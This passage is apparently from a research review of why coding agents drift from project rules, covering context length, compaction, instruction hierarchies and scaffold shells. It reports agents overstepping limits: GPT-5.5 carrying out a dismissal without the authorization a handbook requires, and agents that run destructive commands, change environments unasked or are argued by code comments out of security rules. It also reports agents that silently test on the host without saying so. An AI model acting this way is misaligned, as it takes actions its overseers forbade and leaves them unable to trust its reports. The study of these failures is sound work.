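Experiments on length give mixed results. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, although they could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance fell even when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens so that the models couldn't attend to them. Masked tokens take no share of the attention, so dilution as in the toy case can't explain that result.

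*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) suggests another cause. Masking leaves long gaps between the positions of the remaining tokens, and models never see such gaps in training. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a model found the right information 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible and only 48% to 54% when it was masked. Visible filler can also hurt performance, as when padding a prompt with whitespace to 4,096 tokens cut a small model's score on a knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%. These tests ask for a single answer, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent that has to apply a rule during a long session.

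### Compliance in longer sessions

In OctoBench, Ding and colleagues found that most models were less likely to pass every check on a task in sessions with more turns. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, and its compliance stayed high in long sessions.

This is a correlation, and long sessions differ from short ones in other ways. Hard tasks take more turns, and a long session triggers more of the conditional checks, such as those on commit messages, so the agent has more chances to fail one. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that a long session doesn't have to reduce compliance, but we can't tell from it what reduced compliance in the other models.

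McMillan measured compliance with one simple rule at many points in the same session. Claude Code had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, which it never did without the instruction. In 1,650 sessions, neither the size of the context file (25 to 500 lines) nor the rule's position in it had a detectable effect on compliance. The evidence for no effect is stronger for size than for position, which is relevant to the common advice to keep context files short.

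The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, if an agent followed the rule 95% of the time at the first function, it would follow it about 89% of the time at the sixteenth.

The decline wasn't steady, though, and it was detectable in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions. The median first omission came at the fourth function, which seems early for a rule to have faded in a long context. Later functions may also be of a different kind, such as small helpers that the agent doesn't treat as needing the comment. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it, so a separate study needs to confirm it.

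*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of distance from the instruction. The agent read a file with eight formatting rules at turn 2 of a debugging session. At one of six points between turn 5 and turn 25, it had to write a report that tested all eight. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules at every point.

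Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements, though not every rule fits this pattern. Mistral followed the bans on first-person pronouns and the word "however" in at least 90% of trials throughout. Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing phrase, even at turn 5. Most of the decline in compliance comes from the ban on bullet points and, for Mistral, a ban on code blocks.

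The model may also have copied its own earlier answers, whether they contained forbidden bullet points or the required incident number. This explanation doesn't involve distance, and Gamage's experiment can't fully separate it from dilution.

If copying earlier commands matters, an agent would be most likely to break a rule such as "use `uv run python`" when it reads and edits files for a long time before running its first command. By then the rule would be far back in the context, with no correct commands after it to copy.

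In another part of the experiment, Gamage added 20 descriptions of cloud tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, which generally increased violations. The increase seems to have come mainly from the content of the descriptions rather than their length. Neutral descriptions of similar length had much less effect in the two models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Content accounted for 62% of the increase in one model and all of it in the other.

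A test of newer agents was inconclusive. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four agents in October 2026, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, by giving them a rules file and three successive programming steps. Dhuri had predicted that the rules' influence would fade, so that code from the third step would contain more defects than code from the first. Automatic checks flagged 2.18 more possible defects per 100 added lines at the third step, but the 95% interval (−0.08 to 4.96) included zero. Dhuri also read 31 flagged passages without knowing which set-up they came from, and found that all of them were false alarms. Even a clear increase would therefore have been weak evidence that the agents were losing sight of the rules.

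### Long policy documents

An agent may also lose track of a rule because the document containing it is very long. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks in fictional companies, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A typical request was to deal with the day's email according to the handbook. Programs checked whether the agent had taken every required action and avoided the forbidden ones. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in only 36.2% of trials.

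A single missed criterion counts as a failure, so the agents followed far more than 36.2% of the rules. With one miss allowed, Claude Opus 4.8's score at maximum effort rose from 21.9% to about 46%.

Panavas and colleagues conclude that the handbook acts as a source "whose influence decays with distance". They base this on reading failed runs and didn't measure how compliance changed with distance. Some of their examples point to a different problem. In one task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorize a dismissal, but a vice-president who was neither of them ordered one. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial they examined. In one trial, it searched for written authorization from the two people, found none and went ahead anyway.

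In the failed runs, the agents generally quoted the handbook and cited the relevant sections. An agent that searches for exactly the authorization the handbook requires is still aware of the rule. Compaction didn't cause the failures either, because the sessions averaged about 30 tool calls and were too short to trigger it.

### What compaction removes

Dilution leaves the rule in the context window, whereas compaction can remove it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with seven models and nine rules. In each episode, the agent received a rule, went through routine turns, and then got a request that it could fulfil most naturally by breaking the rule. One rule required the agent to work only in a particular cloud region. A program checked the agent's final tool call for a violation.

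Chen repeated each combination of model, rule and condition three times, for 1,323 episodes in all. The following conditions matter most here:

| What the agent had in its context | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full history, with the rule | 0% |
| A compacted history | 30% |
| A compacted history with the rule added back | 0% |

The models differed widely. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of episodes, and GLM-5.1 never did.

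What mattered was whether the summary preserved the rule. A language model checked this in a subset of the episodes. There were no violations in the 90 episodes where the rule had survived, and violations in 38% of the 315 where it hadn't. (This comparison includes episodes in which Chen deliberately tried to make the summary omit the rule.)

Chen also ruled out context length as the cause of GLM-5.1's violations in this test. The model never broke a visible rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. But 5,900 tokens is short for a coding session, so the test doesn't rule out dilution at 200,000 tokens.

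In a further test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of episodes when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek wrote them. GLM-5.1 itself broke the rules in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. It had done well in the main experiment because its own summaries usually kept the rule. How often an agent drifts after compaction may therefore depend largely on which model writes its summaries.

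The 30% isn't an estimate for everyday coding sessions, because Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 7% of episodes, while with a 15-word limit, only 23% kept it and agents broke it in 28%. A coding scaffold that writes longer summaries may lose fewer rules. But a long session can involve several compactions, and in another of Chen's tests the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

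The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was stored. Compaction didn't increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which Chen's set-up preserved. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

A rule in a context file may therefore be safe from compaction in some scaffolds, such as OpenCode, which puts AGENTS.md in the system prompt. A correction typed into the chat, such as "no, run that in Docker", is at greater risk because compaction summarizes the chat history. A rule the agent read in a README is also at greater risk, because it entered that history as tool output.

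Environment rules are also the kind that compaction affects most. Compaction raised violations by about 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not reading someone's SSH key. Models often follow the safety norms without any instruction, because of their training. Training doesn't teach a model that a particular project runs its tests in a container, so if the model loses that rule, it probably goes back to its default habit.

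### Early changes and repeated mistakes

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind OctoBench, studied a related change called persona drift, in which a model changes how it presents itself. They found that this change didn't build up gradually. For example, a model asked for its favorite programming language may say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but answer "Python" after a long coding session.

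The researchers collected 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, copied them at various points and asked the copies such questions. They then compared the answers with the same model's answers after meaningless filler of equal length. The persona drift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly after that. The sessions contained 169 compactions, which changed the drift by an average of only −0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3.

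If a long context gradually weakened everything the model had learned or read about how to behave, we would expect the drift to grow. The drift did not grow, but this is limited evidence against the dilution of instructions. Both sets of answers came after equally long contexts, so the comparison cancels out any effect of length alone. The questions also tested the model's usual manner, not whether it followed a rule it had read. Finally, the size of the drift depends on which model scores the answers, and five judges disagreed even about its average direction.

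*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 followed an instruction in AGENTS.md over a series of 12 programming requests. One version of the instruction told the agent to skip a repeated security check to save time, and another told it always to perform the check. In half of the experiments, the code comments contained arguments against the instruction the agent had been given.

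The comments often had a large effect. When AGENTS.md required unmasked user data and the comments called for privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never violating the instruction to violating it almost every time. In the experiment on repeated security checks, it broke the instruction in no runs at the start and in all runs by the ninth request. Across all the experiments, Saebo and colleagues found that more steps also increased violations, but "to a much less consistent degree".

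The researchers shuffled the order of the requests, so a rise over time can't be due to harder requests at the end. Later requests were further from the instruction, but they also came after more comments arguing against it. Without the comments, violations were rare in most experiments, which suggests that 12 requests alone usually weren't enough to make an agent abandon the instruction.

In an ordinary repository, the text that conflicts with the rule in AGENTS.md is more likely to be a README that uses plain `pytest` or a script that calls `npm install`. Neither contains an argument against the rule, so they probably influence the agent less than comments written to persuade it.

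An agent's earlier actions can also lead it away from the instruction. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated stock portfolio to maximize profit, while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. The newer models they tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. But some of them, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the wrong direction when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal after taking over.

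Similarly, an agent that has run `npm install` once in a pnpm project might keep using npm, even though the rule is still in its context and hardly further back than before. This would also fit how failures clustered in OctoBench.

### Which cases of drift this fits

Dilution and compaction can't explain drift at the first command of a new chat. They also don't easily explain a switch to the host right after an error in the container, unless compaction happened in between, because the agent was still following the rule one command earlier.

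The explanation fits best when an agent follows a rule for a while and then stops, and the timing can help distinguish dilution from compaction. Dilution should make violations gradually more common, while compaction should make the agent switch suddenly from the container to the host after the summary. A developer with the session log can check this by comparing the commands before and after the compaction.

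Either cause could explain why Claude Code reportedly runs `npm install` occasionally when the context gets long, and so could a constant risk of slipping. Daniel_Welsh's agent went back to npm after he had apparently corrected it in the same chat. Compaction could have removed his correction, although he doesn't say whether the chat was long enough for compaction to occur.

The evidence for compaction is better than the evidence for dilution, because violations rose when Chen removed the rule and fell when Chen restored it. No comparable experiment shows that distance alone makes a coding agent break an environment rule.

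### Varying only the distance

To test dilution, researchers could give an agent the rule "run all tests in the container", add 0, 10,000, 50,000 or 200,000 tokens of source code that contains no commands, and then ask it to run the tests. The task and final request would stay the same, and compaction would be off. The agent would not have run any tests before, so it would have no earlier commands to copy.

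Researchers would also need to separate distance from total length, which they could do by keeping the 200,000 tokens of code in every run and moving the rule from before the code to after it. If compliance were the same in both positions, distance wouldn't matter at that length. If it were lower when the rule came first, distance alone would be enough to cause drift. If compliance in both positions were lower than in a short context, total length would be the cause.

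In another version, the added code could include plain `pytest` commands. If compliance dropped only in this version, that would mean competing examples weaken the rule and distance alone does little. Runs without the rule would show how often the agent would use the host if the rule had lost all its influence.

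## Do agents rank project instructions too low?

The low-priority explanation is that agents drift because they give project files less weight than chat messages, even when they have read the project's rules. Suppose a context file says to run all tests in the container, and the developer types "fix the login bug". An agent that ranks the file lower may follow the container rule only when that is convenient.

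### A ranking designed to stop attackers

Model developers deliberately train models to rank instructions like this. The idea comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which proposed it as a defense against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page. Wallace and colleagues compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems avoid this danger by giving programs different levels of privilege, and the researchers proposed doing the same for instructions, so that a model defers to the more privileged source when two instructions conflict.

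They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels: the system message, the user's messages, and text from third parties, such as tool results. Others have since added levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and treats breaking an instruction from a higher level as worse than breaking one from a lower level.

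A hierarchy of this kind only matters when instructions conflict. A model that applies it perfectly still follows a low-ranked instruction when no higher-ranked one conflicts with it.

### Where a context file ranks

In Codex CLI, each message in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight it should get. Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. The scaffold's note about its sandbox has the developer role, while the project's standing instructions and the request that follows them both have the user role. A standing instruction like "run all tests in the container" therefore has the same priority, by role alone, as a request like "fix the login bug". Someone who wants a rule to rank higher can put it in the Codex setting `developer_instructions`, which gives it the developer role.

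According to Anthropic, Claude Code also gives the model the text of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, as "context, not enforced configuration". If two instructions conflict, such as a developer's personal rule and a project rule, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". The launch option `--append-system-prompt` adds an instruction to the system prompt instead. OpenCode puts AGENTS.md in the system prompt by default, so the same file can outrank the user's request in one scaffold and have the same rank as it in another.

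Tool descriptions cover what each tool does and how the model can call it. In Codex, they come before the context file in the prompt, but Bolin doesn't give them their own role.

A project rule ranks lowest if the agent has to open the file itself, because the text then arrives as a tool result. This can happen when CLAUDE.md tells Claude to read AGENTS.md but doesn't import it. Agents have good reason to distrust such text, since anyone who can add files to a repository could plant instructions in it. But a model trained to be wary of planted instructions may also give too little weight to a maintainer's genuine rule.

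### Two experiments that disagree

In addition to their main benchmark, Ding and colleagues built 32 OctoBench cases that each contain one deliberate contradiction between two of three sources: the system prompt, the user's request and the project's context file. They set no rule about which source should take priority, and used a language model to classify each trajectory by which source the agent had followed.

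When a context file conflicted with the system prompt or the user's request, agents usually didn't follow the context file. Across eight models, they followed the system prompt over the context file in 61% to 94% of runs, and the user's request over it in 67% to 96%. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the context file in 12% of runs when it contradicted the system prompt and in 33% when it contradicted the request.

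Huang and colleagues got a different result in a pilot experiment for Harness-IF. They tested nine models in 916 runs on four pairs of contradictory style rules. The two rules in each pair appeared in different places: the system prompt, the context file, the user's request, a tool description or a skill description. Programs scored every run, and 889 runs had a clear winner.

Context files tied for first place with system prompts and user requests, each with a mean rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions had a mean rank of 3.78 and skill descriptions 4.56. The user request comes last in the prompt, so the tie suggests that models don't simply prioritize the most recent text.

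The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of head-to-head contests into a strength *s* for each competitor. The chance that source *i* beats source *j* is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

Context files had a strength of 0.65 and system prompts 0.57, so a context file should win 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.08), or about 52%, of its conflicts with a system prompt. The other strengths were 0.60 for user requests, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. The table compares the resulting percentages with those from OctoBench:

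| Source that contradicts the context file | Context file wins, OctoBench | Context file wins, Harness-IF estimate |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 6–39% | 52% |
| User's request | 4–33% | 51% |
| Tool description | Not tested | 76% |
| Skill description | Not tested | 87% |

### Why the results may differ

Huang and colleagues put rule A in the context file and rule B in the request for half of the runs, and swapped them for the other half. Ding and colleagues don't describe a swap like this.

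Unless researchers swap which source gives which rule, a habit can look like a ranking. Suppose a model runs plain `pytest` 80% of the time when one source specifies `pytest` and another specifies `uv run pytest`, regardless of which source specifies which. If the context file always specifies `uv run pytest`, the model follows it in only 20% of the conflicts and seems to rank it low. If the researchers swap the two rules, the model follows the context file in 80% of the conflicts. The average is 50%, which shows that the source made no difference.

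OctoBench's percentages also come from few cases. Nearly all the percentages for conflicts between system prompts and context files are multiples of one eighteenth. This suggests about 18 runs per model, probably six cases run three times each. If so, two cases could account for the whole difference between the models at 61% and 94%.

The content of a rule can matter more than its source. Ding and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2.1 never followed a system prompt that banned emojis or limited the length of answers when the user wanted the opposite. But when the system prompt banned `git reset --hard`, a command that can destroy uncommitted work, and the user asked for it, the model obeyed the ban every time, as did five other models. ChatGLM-4.6 always ran the command, in at least one case after apparent precautions such as checking the state of the repository.

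An environment rule probably resembles the length limit more than the Git ban. Running `npm install` on the host looks harmless, so a model has less reason to refuse a request that seems to need it.

The Harness-IF pilot used only four pairs of rules, all about style, and only six of the nine models produced the same order when analyzed separately. The top three sources were too close to rank, so context files may still have a modest disadvantage. The studies also tested different sets of models, and several in the pilot were newer versions of those in OctoBench, such as Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 4.5.

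OctoBench is therefore reasonable evidence that, in a scaffold people use, an agent can follow an instruction that directly contradicts the context file instead of the file itself, but it is weak evidence that the file's rank is the reason. The Harness-IF pilot is a better test of rank and found no disadvantage for context files, but it tested only four style conflicts, which aren't enough to extend that result to commands. Neither study describes a conflict about where commands should run.

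### Most environment rules have no rival

The main objection to the low-priority explanation is that an instruction's rank should matter only when it conflicts with another instruction, and most of the documented cases contain no known conflict. For example, Daniel_Welsh's rules required Cursor's agent to work in Docker, and his account includes no instruction to run npm on the host. The agent could have followed the Docker rule while carrying out a request to add a feature.

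Exceptions include the plan-mode prompt that misdirected chrispicht's plan and Laravel Boost's old advice to use plain `php artisan` in Sail projects. blooming's case may be another. If the plan blooming looked over already included the push to the remote database, the agent had a recent, specific instruction that contradicted an older, general one.

But agents also break many rules when their written instructions don't conflict. Ding and colleagues verified that the instructions in the main OctoBench tasks were consistent with each other, and the models still failed 14% to 20% of the benchmark's checks.

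The main Harness-IF benchmark shows no sign that models pay less attention to low-ranked text when nothing contradicts it, as a defender of the explanation could argue. Its models followed 79.1% of the rules in context files and 73.6% of those in system prompts. The two places contained different rules, so this doesn't prove that context files work better, but a general neglect of context files should have produced the opposite gap.

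Models can follow most of a source's rules when nothing conflicts with them, even if they usually favor other sources in a conflict. Skill descriptions ranked last in the conflict pilot, yet models followed 78.6% of the rules in them in the main benchmark.

Another way to test the explanation is to move a rule into the user's request and see whether compliance improves. Ding and colleagues did something similar with four models. They took tasks where an agent had failed some checks, added those checks to the user's request as explicit constraints, and reran the tasks. The share of failed checks fell from 11.0% to 9.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 14.1% to 8.5% for MiniMax-M2.1, with the other two models in between.

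The change helped, but more than half of the failures remained or were replaced by new ones. We would expect a larger improvement if low rank had been the main cause. Some of the failed rules may already have been in the request, though, and moving those couldn't raise their rank.

In Yang, He and Zhou's experiment with contribution rules, Codex ran a required check in only 2 of 26 runs when the rule was in AGENTS.md, but in all 27 runs after a message told it that it had broken the rule. Rank may not explain this difference, because Codex gives AGENTS.md and chat messages the same role. The message also pointed out a specific mistake when the agent had no other work left to do, which may have mattered more.

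### When the container fails

The best reply to the objection is that a request can become a rival to the rule during a task. "Fix the login bug" doesn't contradict "run all tests in the container" while the container works. But if the container won't start, the agent can no longer test its fix without breaking the rule. It has three options:

- repair the container and carry on
- stop and tell the developer what is wrong
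- test on the host and finish the task

An agent that ranks the developer's request above the context file has a reason to choose the host, even though the developer never asked for that. The request specifies only a goal, but the agent may treat it as permission to do whatever achieves that goal. Message roles don't show the agent which instruction ranks higher, because Codex and Claude Code deliver both the request and the context file as user messages.

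Some earlier results fit this account, such as the ANCHOR failures labelled "deprioritized" and the dismissal that GPT-5.5 carried out after looking for authorization and not finding it. In both, the agents seem to have known the rule but put the task first.

The reply doesn't cover drift at the first command, when nothing has failed yet. An agent that starts a new chat by running npm on the host hasn't had to choose between stopping and finishing the task. Agents also don't always choose to finish. When Sail reported that Docker wasn't running, one agent asked the developer to run the command by hand.

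Researchers could test the reply by varying the state of the container and the location of the rule. The container would work in some runs, need one command to start in others, and be beyond repair in the rest. The rule would appear in the system prompt, the context file or the request. If agents drift because the request competes with the rule, they should rarely drift while the container works and drift more often when it fails. Moving the rule to the system prompt should reduce that increase. If agents drift just as often with a working container, they must have some other reason.

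Another version could add a sentence to the request, such as "If you can't test in the container, stop and tell me." This would remove the implied conflict without changing the rank of the context file. If agents then drifted much less, that would suggest they had misread the request as an instruction to finish no matter what.

### What model developers want agents to do

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should exercise good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A broken container is often such a situation, because few context files say what to do about one.

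The Spec has its own instruction hierarchy, called the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. "Developer" here means whoever builds the application, such as the maker of a scaffold, so the programmer who types requests into a coding agent is a user.

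That programmer has usually accepted or written the context file too, so the chain of command doesn't clearly put either the file or the request first. The model has to use both to work out what the person wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new Model Spec with the old one and finds the hierarchy basically unchanged. But the new version discusses at length the need to follow the letter and spirit of instructions. A model should ask for clarification where necessary, or offer a safer alternative.

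An agent could misuse the idea of following the spirit of an instruction by deciding that the developer only cares about passing tests and that the container is a formality. The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgment with the model's own. In the case of the broken container, this is a reason to ask the developer before testing on the host.

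Mowshowitz describes two other changes to the Spec that bear on drift. The first is that a model shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not run npm on the host shouldn't write a script that runs it or have a sub-agent run it. The second is that users can now explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Unless they do, an agent that installs a missing package on the host should at least report it.

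The Spec describes intended behavior, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. An agent that silently moves its tests to the host may therefore be falling short of its developer's stated aims.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is stricter about when a model must leave work unfinished. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent could still repair the container, because that follows the rule. If the repair failed, it would have to leave the tests unrun and say so. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training when the draft was published. It planned to use a revised version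 to guide the development of its models from 2027.

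## How much do the tools and the setup contribute?

An agent can leave the specified environment even while trying to follow the instruction to use it. Suppose a project keeps its packages in a virtual environment at `.venv`, and the instructions in its context file are to activate that environment and then run `pytest`. The agent does both, in that order, but the tests still run on the host's Python.

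According to the setup explanation, cases like this happen because the scaffold or the machine makes the wrong environment easier to end up in than the right one.

### An activation that lasts for one command

Activating a virtual environment changes the settings of a single shell. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, as Anthropic documents, so the example goes like this:

1. The agent runs `source .venv/bin/activate`. The scaffold starts a shell, and the script puts `.venv/bin` at the front of PATH, the list of folders that the shell searches for programs. The command succeeds and prints nothing.
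2. The shell closes, and the changed PATH is lost with it.
3. The agent runs `pytest`. The scaffold starts a second shell with the original PATH, which leads to the host's pytest or to none at all.
4. If the host has pytest, the tests run with the host's packages. If it doesn't, the agent sees "command not found" and may install pytest on the host.

The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to configure Claude Code to use virtual environments* shows this with two consecutive shells. The first finds the project's Python, but the second finds no Python. Anthropic closed a request for persistent shells as "not planned".

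The agent could have stayed in the environment by joining the two commands, as in `source .venv/bin/activate && pytest`, or by calling `.venv/bin/pytest`, which needs no activation. It drifted even though it did what the rule says, so repeating the rule in capital letters wouldn't help.

In Claude Code's main session, only a change of directory carries over between commands, and only if the command succeeds and ends inside the project. An agent that has seen `cd backend` carry over has some reason to expect that activating an environment will too, but it doesn't. For sub-agents, even the directory resets. If a wrapper script is in `backend/`, a sub-agent that runs `cd backend` in one command and `./run-tests` in the next won't find it.

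Containers have the same problem, because opening a shell in the container doesn't help if the scaffold runs the next command in a new shell on the host. In *Terminal Session Not Persistent in Virtual Environments*, a Cursor user asks the agent to connect to a virtual environment and then install a package. The installation sometimes runs in the environment and sometimes in a new terminal. The user sees the same thing with Docker containers and Vagrant, a tool for managing virtual machines.

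### Shells differ between products and versions

Other tools keep one shell open. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own agents on Claude, instructs them to keep one bash process alive, so an activated environment stays active until that process restarts. The same Claude model can therefore work with either kind of shell. *BashTool* reproduces a prompt from April 2025 which stated that virtual environments persist between commands. An agent with that prompt was right to activate the environment once, but if an agent does the same in Claude Code today, the tests run on the host.

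According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, Gemini CLI runs each command with `bash -c`, which starts a new shell. Docker's *Shell Tool* describes an agent that also uses a new session for every call. Codex CLI 0.135 sends commands through a simulated terminal on macOS and Linux but starts them as plain processes on Windows, according to *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135* (2026). Two colleagues with the same context file may therefore have agents whose shells start differently.

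An update can also change the kind of shell an agent uses. *Terminal tool no longer inherits environment settings (venv, direnv)* reports that Cursor's agent stopped automatically picking up settings from direnv after an update in September 2025. Direnv is a tool that loads a project's settings when a shell enters its folder. The updated Cursor started a kind of shell that skips `.zshrc`, the file where the user had switched direnv on. Moving one line to another file, `.zshenv`, fixed the problem.

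An agent that ran plain `python` before and after the update would have used the right Python one day and the wrong one the next, even if the model and the project's rules stayed the same. When an agent seems to get worse on a particular date, the developer should check for changes in the scaffold before blaming the model.

### Instructions that fail as written

Some instructions don't work even if the agent follows them to the letter. The container has stopped, the wrapper script has a new name, or someone has moved the virtual environment. The agent can usually still do what the developer wanted with a little more work:

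| Problem | How the agent can comply | What counts as drift |
|---|---|---|
| The container has stopped | Start it and run the tests there | Testing on the host without saying so |
| The wrapper is missing | Find its replacement, or ask | Running the plain command without saying so |
| The path is outdated | Find the current environment, or ask | Using the host's Python without saying so |
| Two context files disagree | Follow one and report the conflict, or ask | Using an environment that neither file allows without saying so |

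In each case, the agent has drifted if it could have used the environment it was told to use but switched to another without saying so. An agent that reports "the container wouldn't start, so I tested on the host" at least lets the developer decide how much to trust the test results.

An installed tool can also seem to be missing. *Agent Shell tool runs with empty PATH* describes a Cursor agent whose shell couldn't find even basic Unix programs such as `tr`. The same script worked when the user wrapped it in `zsh -lic`, which loads their normal settings.

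With an empty PATH, plain `python` fails too, so the agent gains nothing by switching to it. A partly filled PATH is more likely to cause drift. The uv installer normally puts uv in the user's home folder, while many systems have Python in a system folder. A shell that searches only the system folders will report that uv doesn't exist but run `python3` normally. An agent that trusts the error message will conclude it can't follow the rule.

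The agent in *Agent shell tool doesn't source login shell, causing pre-commit hooks to fail* had a similar problem with checks that Git runs before each commit. The checks needed an active environment. The agent's shell had none, so they tried to build one from scratch, but the credentials were missing. In a normal terminal, the developer's settings would have activated the environment first.

Benchmarks contain faulty instructions too. The engineers who reviewed ANCHOR's rules judged about 6% infeasible, such as a rule that restricted edits to a directory without the relevant files. They judged about 6% unsuited to the repository, such as a rule that named a tool the repository doesn't use. If each of a task's eight rules independently has a 6% chance of being infeasible, about 39% of tasks (1 − 0.94⁸) contain at least one infeasible rule. Faulty rules, rather than the agents, may therefore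 have caused some of the failures in ANCHOR.

### The same models under two scaffolds

To see how much a scaffold matters, researchers can keep the model and change the software around it. Zhu and colleagues did this with nine models, which attempted the same ANCHOR tasks in OpenCode and in Cline. The table gives the share of all 3,436 checks that each model passed:

| Model | OpenCode | Cline | Difference (points) |
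|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 58.5% | 30.8% | −27.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 51.7% | 45.0% | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.9% | 62.9% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 63.7% | −2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% | 60.5% | +0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 58.0% | 60.6% | +2.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 56.3% | 59.1% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.5% | 49.0% | +10.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 48.4% | +14.1 |

GPT-5.4-Mini passed about 950 fewer checks in Cline, with the same tasks and rules. This large effect can't come from a difference in the model's training. Most of the other differences are much smaller, with a median of about 4 points. The smallest may be due to chance, because Zhu and colleagues didn't repeat the runs to measure random variation.

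We can't tell from this comparison which part of the scaffold is responsible, because switching between Cline and OpenCode changes the system prompt, tools and workflow all at once. A researcher could isolate the system prompt's effect by running Cline with OpenCode's prompt and changing nothing else. Five models followed rules better in Cline and four in OpenCode, so neither scaffold is better for every model.

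Without any added rules, GPT-5.4-Mini solved 31.2% of the tasks in OpenCode but only 23.1% in Cline. So it seems to have worked badly in Cline generally, perhaps because the tools didn't suit it, and breaking rules may have been one symptom. This doesn't explain GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved almost the same share of tasks in both scaffolds (37.4% and 37.7%), but whose pass rate on the checks was 5 points lower in Cline.

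These numbers cover rules of every kind and don't show how often either scaffold sends commands to the host.

### Tools that allow more than the task needs

SWE-MISBEHAVIOR includes a measure closer to environment drift, which is how often agents make unnecessary changes to the environment. Do and colleagues tested three models in OpenHands and two other open-source agents, smolagents and Agno. On the 200 tasks that asked the agent to run or test a function, the rates were:

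| Model | Agno | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 11.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Do and colleagues conclude that both models and tool interfaces shape misbehavior. They attribute some of OpenHands' results to its file tool, which combines reading and writing and keeps write access even when a task only requires reading. Average misbehavior also fell when they gave agents more specialized tools, which is more direct evidence that tools matter.

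The file tool could help explain why Gemini changed existing files without being asked more often in OpenHands (30% of these tasks) than in smolagents (11%). But Qwen3-Coder had the same tool in OpenHands and never did this. The tool is a weaker explanation for why agents install packages or run a stray `git checkout`, because they normally do these through the shell.

Agno's low rates are less impressive because GPT-5 failed to do what the task asked in 98% of its runs there, and an agent that does little of its task has few chances to install anything. The comparison with smolagents is fairer, because GPT-5 failed only 11.5% of the tasks there, compared with 31.5% in OpenHands. The smolagents comparison is still somewhat uncertain, because all the rates for changed environments come from a language-model judge. The judge agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of sampled runs, but few of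 those runs contained violations.

### Agents that do more than they were asked

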